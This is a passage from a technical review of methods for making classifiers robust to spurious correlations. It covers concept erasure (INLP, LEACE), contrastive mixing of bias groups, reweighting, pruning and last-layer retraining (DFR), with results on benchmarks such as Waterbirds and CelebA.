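Some of the lost accuracy probably came from the shortcut, which had raised accuracy from 76% to 84% as the correlation grew. But a model that had only stopped using the attribute should still reach about 75%, as it did on balanced data. The fall to 67% suggests that projection also damaged the core features. Accuracy fell this far even though each probe was trained on tweets of only one sentiment to keep it from simply detecting the label.

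### How projection damages core features

Kumar and colleagues attribute this damage to the direction of the probe. They proved that a linear probe can put weight on the core features even when the bias feature alone predicts the attribute perfectly. If the core features also predict the attribute for the examples nearest the boundary, using them widens the margin. Deleting the probe's direction then removes some of the core features and mixes what remains with the bias feature. Further rounds of deletion cannot undo this, and enough of them can erase the whole representation.

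To test this, they applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the bias attribute, so a sound method would have left the predictions unchanged. One task was to detect number words in sentences, with sentence length as the attribute. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and it fell sooner when the correlation was stronger. The same happened to the contradiction classifier at every level of correlation above zero.

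Stopping early did not solve the problem. When attribute and label agreed in 80% of cases, accuracy on the number-word task began to drop after a few rounds. By then, changing only the sentence length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before removal began. The method had introduced a shortcut into a classifier that had none. Kumar and colleagues kept the head fixed in these tests, so retraining it might partly repair the damage.

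These results also imply that a drop in accuracy during amnesic probing does not prove the model was using the deleted property, because projection can lower the accuracy of a model that never used it. The finding that BERT predicted visible words just as well after phrase-boundary information was deleted is less vulnerable to this objection, since damage to other features would have made the predictions worse.

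### What LEACE guarantees

Removing dozens or hundreds of directions is unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection protected gender in word embeddings from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, while disturbing the relations between other words less. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why one is enough by proving that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the attribute. They call such a representation linearly guarded.

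Half of the proof takes one line. For a linear score s(h) = w·h + c and any convex loss, Jensen's inequality gives

E[ℓ(s(h), a) | a] ≥ ℓ(s(E[h | a]), a).

If the mean E[h | a] is the same for every a, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, so no linear score can have a lower loss. Conversely, if the means differ, a small step away from the constant guess lowers the usual cross-entropy loss.

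LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the means equal while changing the representations as little as possible on average. For a two-valued attribute, let δ be the difference between the two mean representations, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix. If Σ is invertible, the formula reduces to

r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

This removes one dimension and needs no repeated training. In Belrose and colleagues' test on BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase part of speech. INLP removed 360, and a linear probe could still decode some of the information.

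The guarantee applies only to the data used to compute the formula, so new data may show small differences, and it does not cover nonlinear probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both limits by applying LEACE to CelebA with four pretrained image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes. Probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, where 0.5 means guessing. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for fitting and 0.538–0.554 on new images. Small neural networks, used as nonlinear probes, scored 0.863–0.903.

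*Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a projection method based on the gradients of a nonlinear probe instead of the weights of a linear one. But Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear probe from recovering the attribute without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Even for a linear head, protection against linear probes is not sufficient when the attribute and the label are correlated.

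### When the attribute and the label are correlated

The earlier two-feature example, with h₁ = y + noise and h₂ = 3a + noise, shows what goes wrong. Since y and a agree in 95% of training cases, the mean of h₁ also differs between the two values of a. The difference δ is therefore (1.8, 6) rather than (0, 6), and LEACE removes part of the core feature along with the bias feature. The only score left for a linear head is a multiple of

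h₁ − 0.3h₂ = y − 0.9a + noise.

This score has the same average for both values of a, as the theorem requires, but it still depends on a, now in the opposite direction to the original shortcut. Balancing the groups before fitting LEACE makes δ equal to (0, 6), and the method then removes exactly h₂.

| | LEACE fitted on the biased data | LEACE fitted on balanced groups |
|---|---|---|
| Score left for the head | h₁ − 0.3h₂ | h₁ |
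| Accuracy on bias-aligned groups | 53.8% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy on bias-conflicting groups | 96.6% | 84.1% |
| Predictions that flip when only a flips | 42.7% | 0% |

In the biased case, a linear probe trained on the same data does not detect the attribute, yet changing the attribute flips more than 40% of the predictions. Linear removal can therefore hide an attribute from a linear probe without stopping the classifier from relying on it.

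He and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. Let β be the difference in the frequency of the positive class between the two attribute values, and let d be the average difference in score between the classes, assumed equal for both values. If the representation is linearly guarded, then within each class the average score must shift by −βd from one attribute value to the other. In the example, β is 0.9 and d is 2, so the shift is −1.8. Without that shift, the label's correlation with the attribute would make the overall average score differ between the attribute values. A linear score avoids the shift only if it no longer distinguishes the classes.

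They observed this effect in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. The researchers then equalised the means only within each class, which would remove exactly h₂ in the two-feature example, and the AUROC recovered to 0.865. However, within each class, the strongest attackers could still detect the tube about as well as after ordinary LEACE, with an AUROC of 0.77 in both cases.

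The same conflict may explain a result of Belrose and colleagues. They used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, with profession as the label. The typical gap between men and women in the share of correctly classified biographies fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they refitted the linear head on the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. Men and women can have equal average scores overall but different average scores within a profession such as nursing, so a new head can recover some of the difference.

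### Removing the background from pretrained image features

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tested attribute removal on Waterbirds. They froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained a linear head on its 2,048 features. The standard head had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%.

The first experiments deleted individual features. They used outlines of the birds to estimate how strongly each feature responded to the bird and to the background. A head trained on the 100 features most specific to the bird reached 67.7%. Information about the background was therefore partly confined to particular features, but not enough for deletion to remove it cleanly. Deleting features this way made the results worse with DINOv2, a more recent image model.

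Their more successful method learned a linear transformation that split the representation h into three parts: h_y for the label, h_a for the background and a remainder. It minimised

ℓ(ŷ, y) + ℓ(â, a) + 10‖ĥ − h‖ + 50 HSIC(h_y, h_a).

The first two terms make h_y predict the bird (ŷ) and h_a the background (â). The third keeps enough information to reconstruct the original representation as ĥ. The last penalises statistical dependence between h_y and h_a, measured by the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. The researchers repeated images from the rare groups until all groups were equally represented. Without this step, the last term would have penalised the real correlation between bird and background in the training data.

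Training a head on h_y alone raised worst-group accuracy to 78.7%, and keeping only the 20 directions along which h_y varied most raised it to 81.7%. This is good evidence that removing spurious features can help, although the accuracies do not show whether a probe could still find the background in h_y.

This result is weaker evidence that removal is necessary. To get an upper bound, Darbinyan and colleagues trained ordinary linear heads on the original representation, using the balanced test images. These heads reached 82.9% (standard deviation 3.9 points) without removing anything. Removal achieved a similar result using biased images, but it needed a background label for each one.

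### Deleting training examples is a different operation

Alvi and colleagues call their method "joint learning and unlearning", but "machine unlearning" usually means changing a trained model so that it approximates one trained without certain examples, for instance because a person has asked for their data to be deleted. It aims to remove the influence of those examples, not an attribute, so the resulting model may still encode the bias attribute and rely on it.

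The two operations can also interfere with each other. In *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to make biased classifiers forget a class and found that standard methods tended to erase the shortcut instead. After one such procedure, a linear probe for the bias attribute became much less accurate, while the classifier got better at recognising bias-conflicting examples of the class it was supposed to forget. On Waterbirds, a common method that increases the loss on the images to be forgotten left the classifier 45.2% accurate on one background group of the forgotten class and 1.8% accurate on the other. A model retrained without the class scored zero on both. Kwon and colleagues' method, which treats parameters linked to the class and to the shortcut separately, lowered the higher figure to 12.1%.

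Other researchers delete examples to reduce bias. Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, tried this on a CelebA classifier that detects smiles, with gender as the bias attribute. Retraining from scratch without the chosen images widened the gap between men's and women's rates of "smiling" predictions by about 30%. When they instead raised the loss on those images, the gap shrank by 97%, but test accuracy fell from 94.2% to 50.9%, close to random guessing, which would also give men and women equal rates.

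## Mixing the bias groups within each class

Mixing avoids the conflict between removing an attribute and keeping a label correlated with it because it compares only examples of the same class. A waterbird on land should have much the same representation as a waterbird on water, but waterbirds and landbirds can keep their representations as far apart as classification requires.

In symbols, full removal means I(h; a) = 0, and complete mixing means I(h; a | y) = 0. The chain rule for mutual information connects the two:

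I(h; a) ≤ I(y; a) + I(h; a | y).

If the groups are balanced, complete mixing also removes the attribute overall, because I(y; a) is zero. Otherwise, a perfectly mixed representation can still reveal the attribute through the label, as h₁ alone did in the two-feature example. By contrast, LEACE fitted on the same biased data equalised the overall averages but not the averages within each class.

*Correct-N-Contrast* tests this difference on real images by comparing its mixing method with gradient reversal, which tries to hide the attribute regardless of class. The gradient-reversal adversary used a standard network's class predictions as guesses of the background or gender, so hiding them also hid much of the class label. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA was 37.4% and 28.1% with gradient reversal, 62.6% and 47.7% with standard training, and 88.5% and 88.8% with mixing. The comparison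 doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because the two methods also differ in their losses and in how they sample images.

### Contrasting images that a first network confuses

The mixing method works in three steps:

1. Train a first network in the standard way, but with a strong weight penalty or for a short time, so that it learns the shortcut without memorising the exceptions. Its predictions, or clusters of its representations, stand in for attribute labels. They matched the background in 94.7% of Waterbirds images and gender in 84.0% of CelebA images.
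2. Choose an image, called the anchor, such as a waterbird that the first network labelled correctly. Draw "positives" from the same class with a different prediction. These are waterbirds that the network took for landbirds, mostly on land. Draw "negatives" from the other class with the same prediction. These are landbirds that it took for waterbirds, mostly on water.
3. Train a second network to bring the positives closer to the anchor and push the negatives away, while also learning to classify the images.

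Let z be the anchor's representation scaled to length one, and let z⁺ and z⁻ be those of the M positives and N negatives. The contrastive loss is

L_con = −(1/M) Σₘ log [exp(z·zₘ⁺/τ) / (Σⱼ exp(z·zⱼ⁺/τ) + Σₙ exp(z·zₙ⁻/τ))].

The product z·z⁺ is the cosine similarity of two representations. The temperature τ, set to 0.1 for Waterbirds, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The full objective weights this loss by 0.75 and the classification loss by 0.25.

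The sampling also rebalances the data. The method uses a positive as a second anchor and draws negatives for it too, to get more comparisons from each batch. With two classes, every batch therefore contains equal numbers of images from all four inferred groups (17 from each on Waterbirds). Images of waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set but about a quarter of these batches, which the classification loss also uses.

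Some of the gain probably comes from balancing. On a five-class Colored MNIST in which 99.5% of the images follow the colour pairing, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The method reached 77.4% with a contrastive loss weight of 0.8, and still reached 70.4% when the weight was cut to 0.2. The researchers did not report results for a weight of zero, which would have isolated the effect of balancing.

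Other comparisons suggest that mixing itself helps. Just Train Twice, which only repeats the images that a first network misclassified, reached 83.8% on Waterbirds and 81.5% on CelebA, about five and seven points below the mixing method. When both methods used the true colours in Colored MNIST, Just Train Twice reached 78.4% and mixing 80.6%. The gap widened when the researchers replaced a quarter of those colour labels at random, with Just Train Twice at 43.6% and mixing at 53.2%.

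In another variant, they trained the feature extractor with only the contrastive loss, froze it, and then trained the head with the ordinary classification loss. This gave 84.0% on Waterbirds. Leaving the feature extractor unfrozen while training on biased data undid the benefit of mixing, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy returned to about the level of standard training.

### The alignment measure

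To measure mixing, the researchers used an alignment loss, the average distance between images of the same class in two groups G and G′:

L_align(G, G′) = (1/(|G||G′|)) Σ_{x in G} Σ_{x′ in G′} ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

For a class with more than two groups, they take the largest value over all pairs. They proved that, within a class and with probability at least 1 − δ,

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B C₁ L_align + C₂ √(8 log(k/δ)/n).

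Here B limits the size of the head's weights, C₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the head's output, and C₂ is the largest possible loss. The class has k groups, and the smallest has n training images. The first term arises because two representations a distance D apart get scores at most BD apart, so their losses are at most BC₁D apart. The second term allows for differences between the training images and the population.

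Under this bound, good alignment is sufficient for similar losses across groups, but it isn't necessary. The core-only head in the two-feature example treats both groups of a class alike even though their centres are 6 units apart. The bound is also weak for small groups. With the 56 waterbirds on land and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.73 times the largest possible loss.

The link is closer in the experiments. As the researchers strengthened the colour correlation in Colored MNIST, standard training produced lower worst-group accuracy, a higher alignment loss and more mutual information between the representation and colour. Accuracy fell especially sharply when the representation contained more information about colour than about the digit. The researchers estimated mutual information with a linear probe on test images, so these estimates measure linear decodability.

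The table compares versions of the method on Waterbirds. In the published results, the last row's worst-group accuracy is higher than its average accuracy, which is impossible. The two columns appear to have been swapped, so the table switches them back.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Alignment loss | Information about bird | Information about background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives and negatives chosen by class only | 62.3% | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
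| Negatives from the other class, any prediction | 82.2% | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Negatives with the same prediction, any class | 86.1% | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Full method | 88.5% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.002 |
| Alignment loss minimised directly | 82.3% | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Pulling a class together without regard to the bias groups did not improve accuracy here over standard training, which scored 62.6%. Among the four contrastive versions, accuracy rose as information about the background fell, and the alignment loss predicted accuracy less reliably. Minimising the alignment loss directly gave by far the lowest value, but the background was still easy to decode. Distance depends on scale, so a network can bring groups closer by shrinking all its representations without making the groups any harder to separate.

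The last row also shows that decodability does not determine accuracy. The network in that row had twice as much information about the background in its representation as the network in the second row, but their worst-group accuracies were almost the same.

On CelebA, the full method left 0.145 units of information about gender in the representation. A completely mixed representation could contain at most about 0.04, the amount that hair colour itself supplies given the group sizes in the test set. Gender therefore still seems partly decodable within the classes, although the 0.145 may be inflated because the probe was fitted and scored on the same images. Even so, worst-group accuracy was 88.8%, practically the same as group DRO's 88.9%.

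### Reweighting clusters without a mixing loss

Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, rebalanced the data without any loss that draws groups together. They trained a first network in the standard way and clustered its representations within each class. Each cluster served as a "pseudo-attribute", a guess at the value of an unknown bias attribute. They then trained a second network, giving each example in cluster k the weight

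ω_k = (average loss in cluster k) / N_k,

where N_k is the number of examples in the cluster. The cluster's total weight is therefore its average loss, whatever its size. Small clusters with high losses count for much more than in standard training.

On CelebA, with blond hair as the label and gender as the bias attribute, this doubled worst-group accuracy. The researchers also tested simpler weights:

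| Weighting | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 41.0% |
| Class size | 53.6% |
| Cluster loss | 57.4% |
| Cluster size | 76.6% |
| Cluster loss and size | 82.5% |
| Group DRO, with true gender labels | 87.9% |

Correcting only for the rarity of blond hair produced less than a third of the gain, so the clusters added useful information. Across 26 CelebA labels with gender as the bias attribute, however, class weights alone produced about two thirds of the average gain, without guessing any bias groups. Average worst-group accuracy was 36.8% with standard training, 58.0% with class weights and 67.8% with cluster weights. On Waterbirds, cluster weights raised worst-group accuracy from 62.4% to 71.4%, compared with 80.8% for group DRO.

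Plots of the representations nevertheless show men and women more mixed after reweighting. This means mixing can be a by-product of balanced training, so finding it alongside high accuracy does not prove that it improved accuracy.

### Pruning a network to break up clusters

PRUSC, the method of Le and colleagues, starts from a fully trained network and looks for a smaller network inside it that does not group images by the bias attribute. On CelebA, sorting the original representations into eight clusters gave clusters that were 97% pure in gender. The method then has three steps:

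1. Build a subset of about 10% of the training data with equal numbers from each class. Include every image that lies in a cluster dominated by another class, and draw the rest evenly from the other clusters.
2. Freeze the network's weights and learn which of them to keep. The loss combines classification, a penalty on the number of weights kept, and a contrastive term. Positives are images of the same class in other clusters, and negatives are images in the same cluster, whatever their class. About half of the weights remain.
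3. Fine-tune the remaining weights on the balanced subset, using only the classification loss.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 49.7% to 89.7% on CelebA and from 74.9% to 82.5% on Waterbirds. On ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion images in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions, it rose from 34.4% to 75.1%.

Le and colleagues tested the components separately on CelebA, using the smaller ResNet-18:

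| Pruning | Fine-tuning on the balanced subset | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50.2% | 89.4% |
| With contrastive loss | None | 43.7% | 89.6% |
| None | Last layer | 79.5% | 83.8% |
| None | Whole network | 78.9% | 87.9% |
| Without contrastive loss | Remaining network | 41.8% | 91.5% |
| With contrastive loss | Remaining network | 89.6% | 90.1% |

Contrastive pruning alone did not help the worst group, although the pruned network still worked, judging by its average accuracy. Balanced fine-tuning alone gained 29 points, and adding contrastive pruning gained another 10. Mixing the bias groups therefore seems to have helped only when the classifier was also adjusted on balanced data.

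The size of its contribution is uncertain. The 48-point difference between the last two rows is a poor estimate, because pruning without the contrastive loss somehow cancelled the whole benefit of balanced fine-tuning. With a ResNet-50, fine-tuning only the last layer on the inferred subset gave 67.7%, so the rest of the method would account for 22 points instead of 10.

The clusters also followed attributes other than gender. Accuracy on blond people with beards rose from 42.3% to 92.1%, although the test set has only 64 of them. When Le and colleagues used true gender labels instead of clusters, worst-group accuracy was 84.8%, lower than with clusters. Breaking up several kinds of cluster at once may have helped, but the experiment does not isolate this effect.

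### Distilling deep layers into shallow ones

In *Debiasify*, Bayasi, Fayyad and colleagues (2024) applied mixing at an earlier layer. They first trained ResNet-18 networks to predict facial attributes such as blond hair. They then froze the networks and used unbiased validation data to fit linear probes for gender at different depths. Gender was generally less decodable in deeper layers, which suggested using a deep layer as a teacher for a shallow one, a form of distillation.

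After a short period of standard training, their method clusters the shallow layer's features within each class. It then minimises

L_class + α Σ_y Σ_k MMD²(P_y, P_{k,y}) + L_KL,

where P_y is the distribution of class y in the deep layer and P_{k,y} is the distribution of one of its clusters in the shallow layer. L_class trains a classifier at each of the two layers, and L_KL makes their predictions agree. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between two distributions and, with the kernel used here, is zero only if they are identical. If every cluster in a class matches the same deep distribution, the clusters also match one another. The method gives no example extra weight.

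After this training, gender was less decodable than in the standard network at every depth tested. But removing the MMD term, which mixes the groups, left much of the accuracy gain intact. The table gives worst-group accuracies. The bias attribute is gender for the CelebA tasks and skin tone for Fitzpatrick, a collection of skin-lesion images.

| Task | Standard training | Without the mixing term | Full method |
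|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, double chin | 21.3% | 69.9% | 78.7% |
| CelebA, wearing a necklace | 2.7% | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Fitzpatrick, type of skin lesion | 36.7% | 46.5% | 59.2% |

On the two CelebA tasks, about 85% and 92% of the gain remained without the mixing term. It is unclear why the other terms would help so much, since they train and align the two classifiers without using the clusters. The baseline may be part of the explanation, because the CelebA results for standard training are identical to those of Seo and colleagues, who used different training settings. On the skin-lesion task, the mixing term accounts for more than half of the gain.

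The term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 83.3% to 87.8%. The paper's comparison with other methods on this dataset is less reliable, because its figures for those methods match the ones Seo and colleagues reported for the reverse task, in which the network predicts the background and the bird is the bias attribute.

### Pulling examples towards a neutral centre

A newer method separates the effects of mixing and balancing more clearly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, freeze a trained feature extractor and compute the average representation, or centre, of each class. They then split each class k into examples closest to their own centre, V_k, and examples closer to another class's centre, U_k. If the bias feature is strong, U_k contains the bias-conflicting examples. Giving both groups equal weight produces a neutral centre,

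C_k = ½ mean(U_k) + ½ mean(V_k).

In a simplified model where the core feature has strength 1, the bias feature has strength B, and the attribute agrees with the label with probability ρ, they proved that this split is correct when (2ρ − 1)B² > 1. At 95% agreement, the bias feature needs to be only about 5% stronger than the core feature. The model has no noise in these two features, but the split also works well in the earlier two-feature example, where B = 3. There, 99.3% of the bias-conflicting examples are closer to the wrong class's centre. For the class y = 1, the ordinary centre is at h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 2.7, while the neutral centre is at about h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.

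The method next learns to shift and scale each coordinate of the representation so that examples move towards their class's neutral centre. A coordinate on which the neutral centres coincide, such as h₂, shrinks towards a constant. In this case mixing within each class also removes the attribute overall. Finally, the method trains a new head on equal numbers of examples from the two inferred groups. On Waterbirds, Li and colleagues tested the transformation and the balanced sampling separately:

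| Features | Sampling for the head | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 72.6% |
| Transformed | Ordinary | 87.9% |
| Original | Balanced | 86.9% |
| Transformed | Balanced | 91.4% |

Either change alone achieved most of the gain, so neither was necessary for a large improvement. However, the transformation still used balanced data in Waterbirds, because Li and colleagues learned it on the validation set, which is balanced in that dataset. On CelebA, where the validation set is biased, the full method still raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 84.3%.

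The choice of centre was crucial, because pulling a class's examples together helps little if the point they move towards still reflects the bias. Replacing U_k and V_k with random examples made the target roughly the ordinary class average, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 74.0%.

Li and colleagues also applied the new head to the original features, without the transformation. It still performed well, though slightly worse than with it. The original features contained everything the transformation had suppressed, so the head had largely learned to ignore the background and no longer needed a mixed representation.

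## Keeping the features and retraining the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), a method from Kirichenko and colleagues, retrains only a classifier's last layer. It directly tests whether the classifier can stop relying on a bias attribute that its representation still contains.

### How Deep Feature Reweighting works

The method has five steps:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way on the biased training set, without group labels.
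2. Discard the head, freeze the feature extractor, and compute the representation of every image in a separate validation set with known groups.
3. Draw a balanced subset that contains every image from the smallest group and an equal number of random images from each of the others. Rescale each feature to mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Fit a new linear head to this subset by logistic regression.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random subsets, and average the weights.

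For two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, the new head minimises

(1/m) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|,

where m is the number of images in the subset. The last term is an ℓ1 penalty, which sets the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. It matters because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, while a balanced Waterbirds subset has only 532 images. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. The strength λ is the only setting to tune. The researchers chose it by fitting heads on half of the validation set and comparing their worst-group accuracy on the other half.

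In the balanced subset, the background no longer predicts the bird, so relying on it does not lower the loss, as in the two-feature example.

The table gives worst-group accuracies on four datasets. The MultiNLI task is to decide how two sentences are logically related, and the bias attribute is the presence of negation words. The CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments, and the bias attribute is whether a comment mentions groups such as women or Muslims.

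| Dataset | Standard training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

DFR roughly matched group DRO on three of the four datasets without any group labels for the training images. However, it had the advantage of fitting its last layer on validation images that group DRO used only to choose settings. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both Waterbirds and CelebA. Some loss is expected because these averages weight the groups in the same proportions as the biased training data, where the shortcut helps.

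Retraining the last block of layers on the balanced validation images, instead of only the last layer, lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.1% to 90.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 83.0% on CelebA.

The choice of images for the new head matters more. Fitting it on balanced subsets of the training set instead of validation images gave a worst-group accuracy of only 80.7% on CelebA, even though the training set has over seven times as many blond men. Memorisation is a likely reason. The feature extractor has already fitted the training images of blond men, so it may represent them differently from new ones. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0% when the researchers trained the feature extractor without any blond men and then fitted the head on balanced training images that included them, which supports this explanation.

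### Finding core features in a model that ignores them

DFR can work only if standard training produces usable core features. To test this on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with plain grey. This raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7% for a network trained on the usual dataset, in which 95% of images are bias-aligned, and from 38.4% to 94.0% for one trained with no bias-conflicting images. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%, so the biased networks had learned to recognise the birds almost as well.

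The same happened when the bird and background swapped roles. When the task was to name the background and the bird was the bias attribute, a network trained on a set in which 95% of images were bias-aligned had 77.4% accuracy in its worst group. Worst-group accuracy was 93.1% once the researchers removed the birds. Waterbirds networks therefore use whichever of the two features accompanies the label, rather than favoring the background.

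The researchers also compared the scores that a network gave to complete images, to birds alone and to backgrounds alone. To a good approximation,

score(image) ≈ score(bird) + score.

The network therefore processes the two features almost independently and adds the results at the end. This structure suits a new linear head, which can reduce one feature's contribution without changing the other's.

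Blanking out part of an image is an imperfect test, because a network may treat the blank area as evidence. The researchers therefore also trained new heads on frozen features from artificial tasks. Each of their Dominoes images has a handwritten 0 or 1 on top, which is easy to classify, and a harder picture below, which defines the label. In one version, the lower picture is a 7 or a 9. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network relied entirely on the top half, and its worst-group accuracy was zero. A new head fitted on balanced data reached about 99%.

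High accuracy from a new head does not prove that the network learned the core feature from the biased data, since features learned for one picture may also suit another. As a control, the researchers trained a network on the top digits alone, then fitted a head to recognise the lower picture. For the digits 7 and 9, the control reached 92.5%, less than the network trained on complete images, so training on the complete images had improved the features. For coats and dresses, the control reached 92.1%, about the same as the network trained on complete images with perfect correlation, so that result is only weak evidence that the network had learned to recognise clothing. At correlations of 99% and 95%, new heads were more accurate than the control on every version of the task, including the hardest, which used photographs of cars and trucks.

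On the five-class Colored MNIST, where the core feature is the digit and the bias attribute its colour, worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Training images that follow the colour pairing | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Training without any correlation gave 94.5%. A new head therefore recovers nearly all of the loss at correlations up to 95%, but not at stronger ones. At a correlation of 99.5%, DFR did about as well as *Correct-N-Contrast*, which used true colour labels to mix the colours in the representation and reached 80.6%.

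Waterbirds is weaker evidence of what standard training learns, because networks usually start from features pretrained on ImageNet. Without pretraining, DFR raised worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%. Training a new last layer on a pretrained network, without fine-tuning the rest on Waterbirds, gave 88.7%. Most of the useful bird features evidently came from ImageNet. But on CelebA, DFR reached 85.0% with a network trained from scratch, so the biased data were enough to learn hair colour.

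### The source of group DRO's advantage

Group DRO trains the whole network, so its high worst-group accuracy might come from better features, a better head, or both. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) separated these possibilities in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. If group DRO produces better core features, its advantage should remain after every network gets a new head fitted by the same procedure.

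DFR eliminated group DRO's advantage over standard training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for standard training and 90.6% for group DRO before DFR, and 91.1% and 90.0% after it. The researchers repeated the comparison on four other image and text datasets, and added methods that weight the loss by the size of each group or class. In a sixth dataset, of chest X-rays, the training images have no group labels, so the researchers compared standard training only with weighting by class. After DFR, no method beat standard training by more than one or two points on any dataset.

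Replacing the last layer with DFR generally did not improve the best networks trained with group DRO. Their original last layers were therefore already close to the best that their features allowed. The only exception was on a dataset of satellite photographs, where the validation and test images were more recent than the training images, so the new last layer could also adapt to the change over time.

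Group DRO networks that had trained for too long often had poor worst-group accuracy, and retraining the last layer with DFR improved it greatly. The networks still encoded the core feature after the extra training, and the decline came mainly from the last layer. This helps to explain why group DRO needs early stopping or a strong weight penalty, although neither improved the features themselves much.

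The choice of network and its pretraining did affect the features. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA and 40 on the satellite photographs. On all three datasets, worst-group accuracy after DFR rose roughly linearly with average accuracy before DFR. Before DFR, the relation between the two accuracies was much looser on Waterbirds and CelebA, and many Waterbirds networks had a worst-group accuracy near 20% regardless of their average accuracy. ConvNeXt Large, a recent convolutional network, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after DFR, well above group DRO with a ResNet-50.

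Part of this relation may come from the pretraining data, because the larger ImageNet collection used for the best networks includes many of the bird species in Waterbirds. One ConvNeXt reached 94.0% with only a new last layer and 94.3% when the rest of the network was also trained on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning. Training on the task itself had a clearer benefit on CelebA.

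The linear relation did not hold on the chest X-rays, where the task was again to detect a collapsed lung and the bias attribute was a chest drain. The data contained no healthy patients with a drain, so the researchers could not balance the groups, and DFR brought smaller and less consistent gains.

### Retraining leaves the attribute decodable

These results are the strongest evidence that removing the bias attribute is unnecessary. DFR does not alter the representation, so any probe for the bias attribute performs exactly as well after retraining as before. Izmailov and colleagues fitted such probes to their Waterbirds networks and identified the background with about 91% accuracy even in the worst group. Standard training did not consistently make the background easier or harder to decode. A classifier can therefore do well in every group even when its representation reveals the background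 about as reliably as the bird.

The background in Waterbirds is an easy shortcut to the label, unlike the phrase boundaries in BERT, and the original head relied on it. Only the head changed, so the improvement cannot come from removal or mixing.

On CelebA, however, standard training on hair colour made gender less decodable in many networks than in the pretrained features, although the training objective did not require it. This drop in decodability does not explain the later gain from DFR, because the features were frozen by then.

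A classifier with high worst-group accuracy may still rely on the bias attribute to some extent. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, reproduced DFR on Waterbirds and reported accuracy for each group. With the original head, accuracy was lower on the opposite background than on the usual one, by 13.1 points for landbirds and 23.7 for waterbirds. With the retrained head, the differences were 4.2 and 2.5 points, which suggests the background still has a small influence.

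### Features that respond to both

Le and colleagues also tested DFR on the ISIC skin-lesion images, where nearly half of the benign lesions, but no malignant ones, have coloured patches beside them. To create the missing group, they pasted patches into 60 malignant images for validation and 479 for testing. They then retrained the last layer on balanced validation data.

| Group | Standard training | DFR |
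|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The reported accuracy gain for malignant lesions without a patch, the worst group under standard training, is 21 points. But a different group has the lowest accuracy after retraining, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose by only 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%. Average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%.

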